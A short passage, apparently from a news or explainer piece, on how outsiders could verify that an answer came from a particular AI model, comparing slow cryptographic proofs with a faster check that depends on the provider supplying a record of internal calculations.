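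Outsiders would still have to trust that the labels were accurate. Researchers have developed cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster alternative checks a compact record of the model's internal calculations, but the provider has to agree to supply that record.
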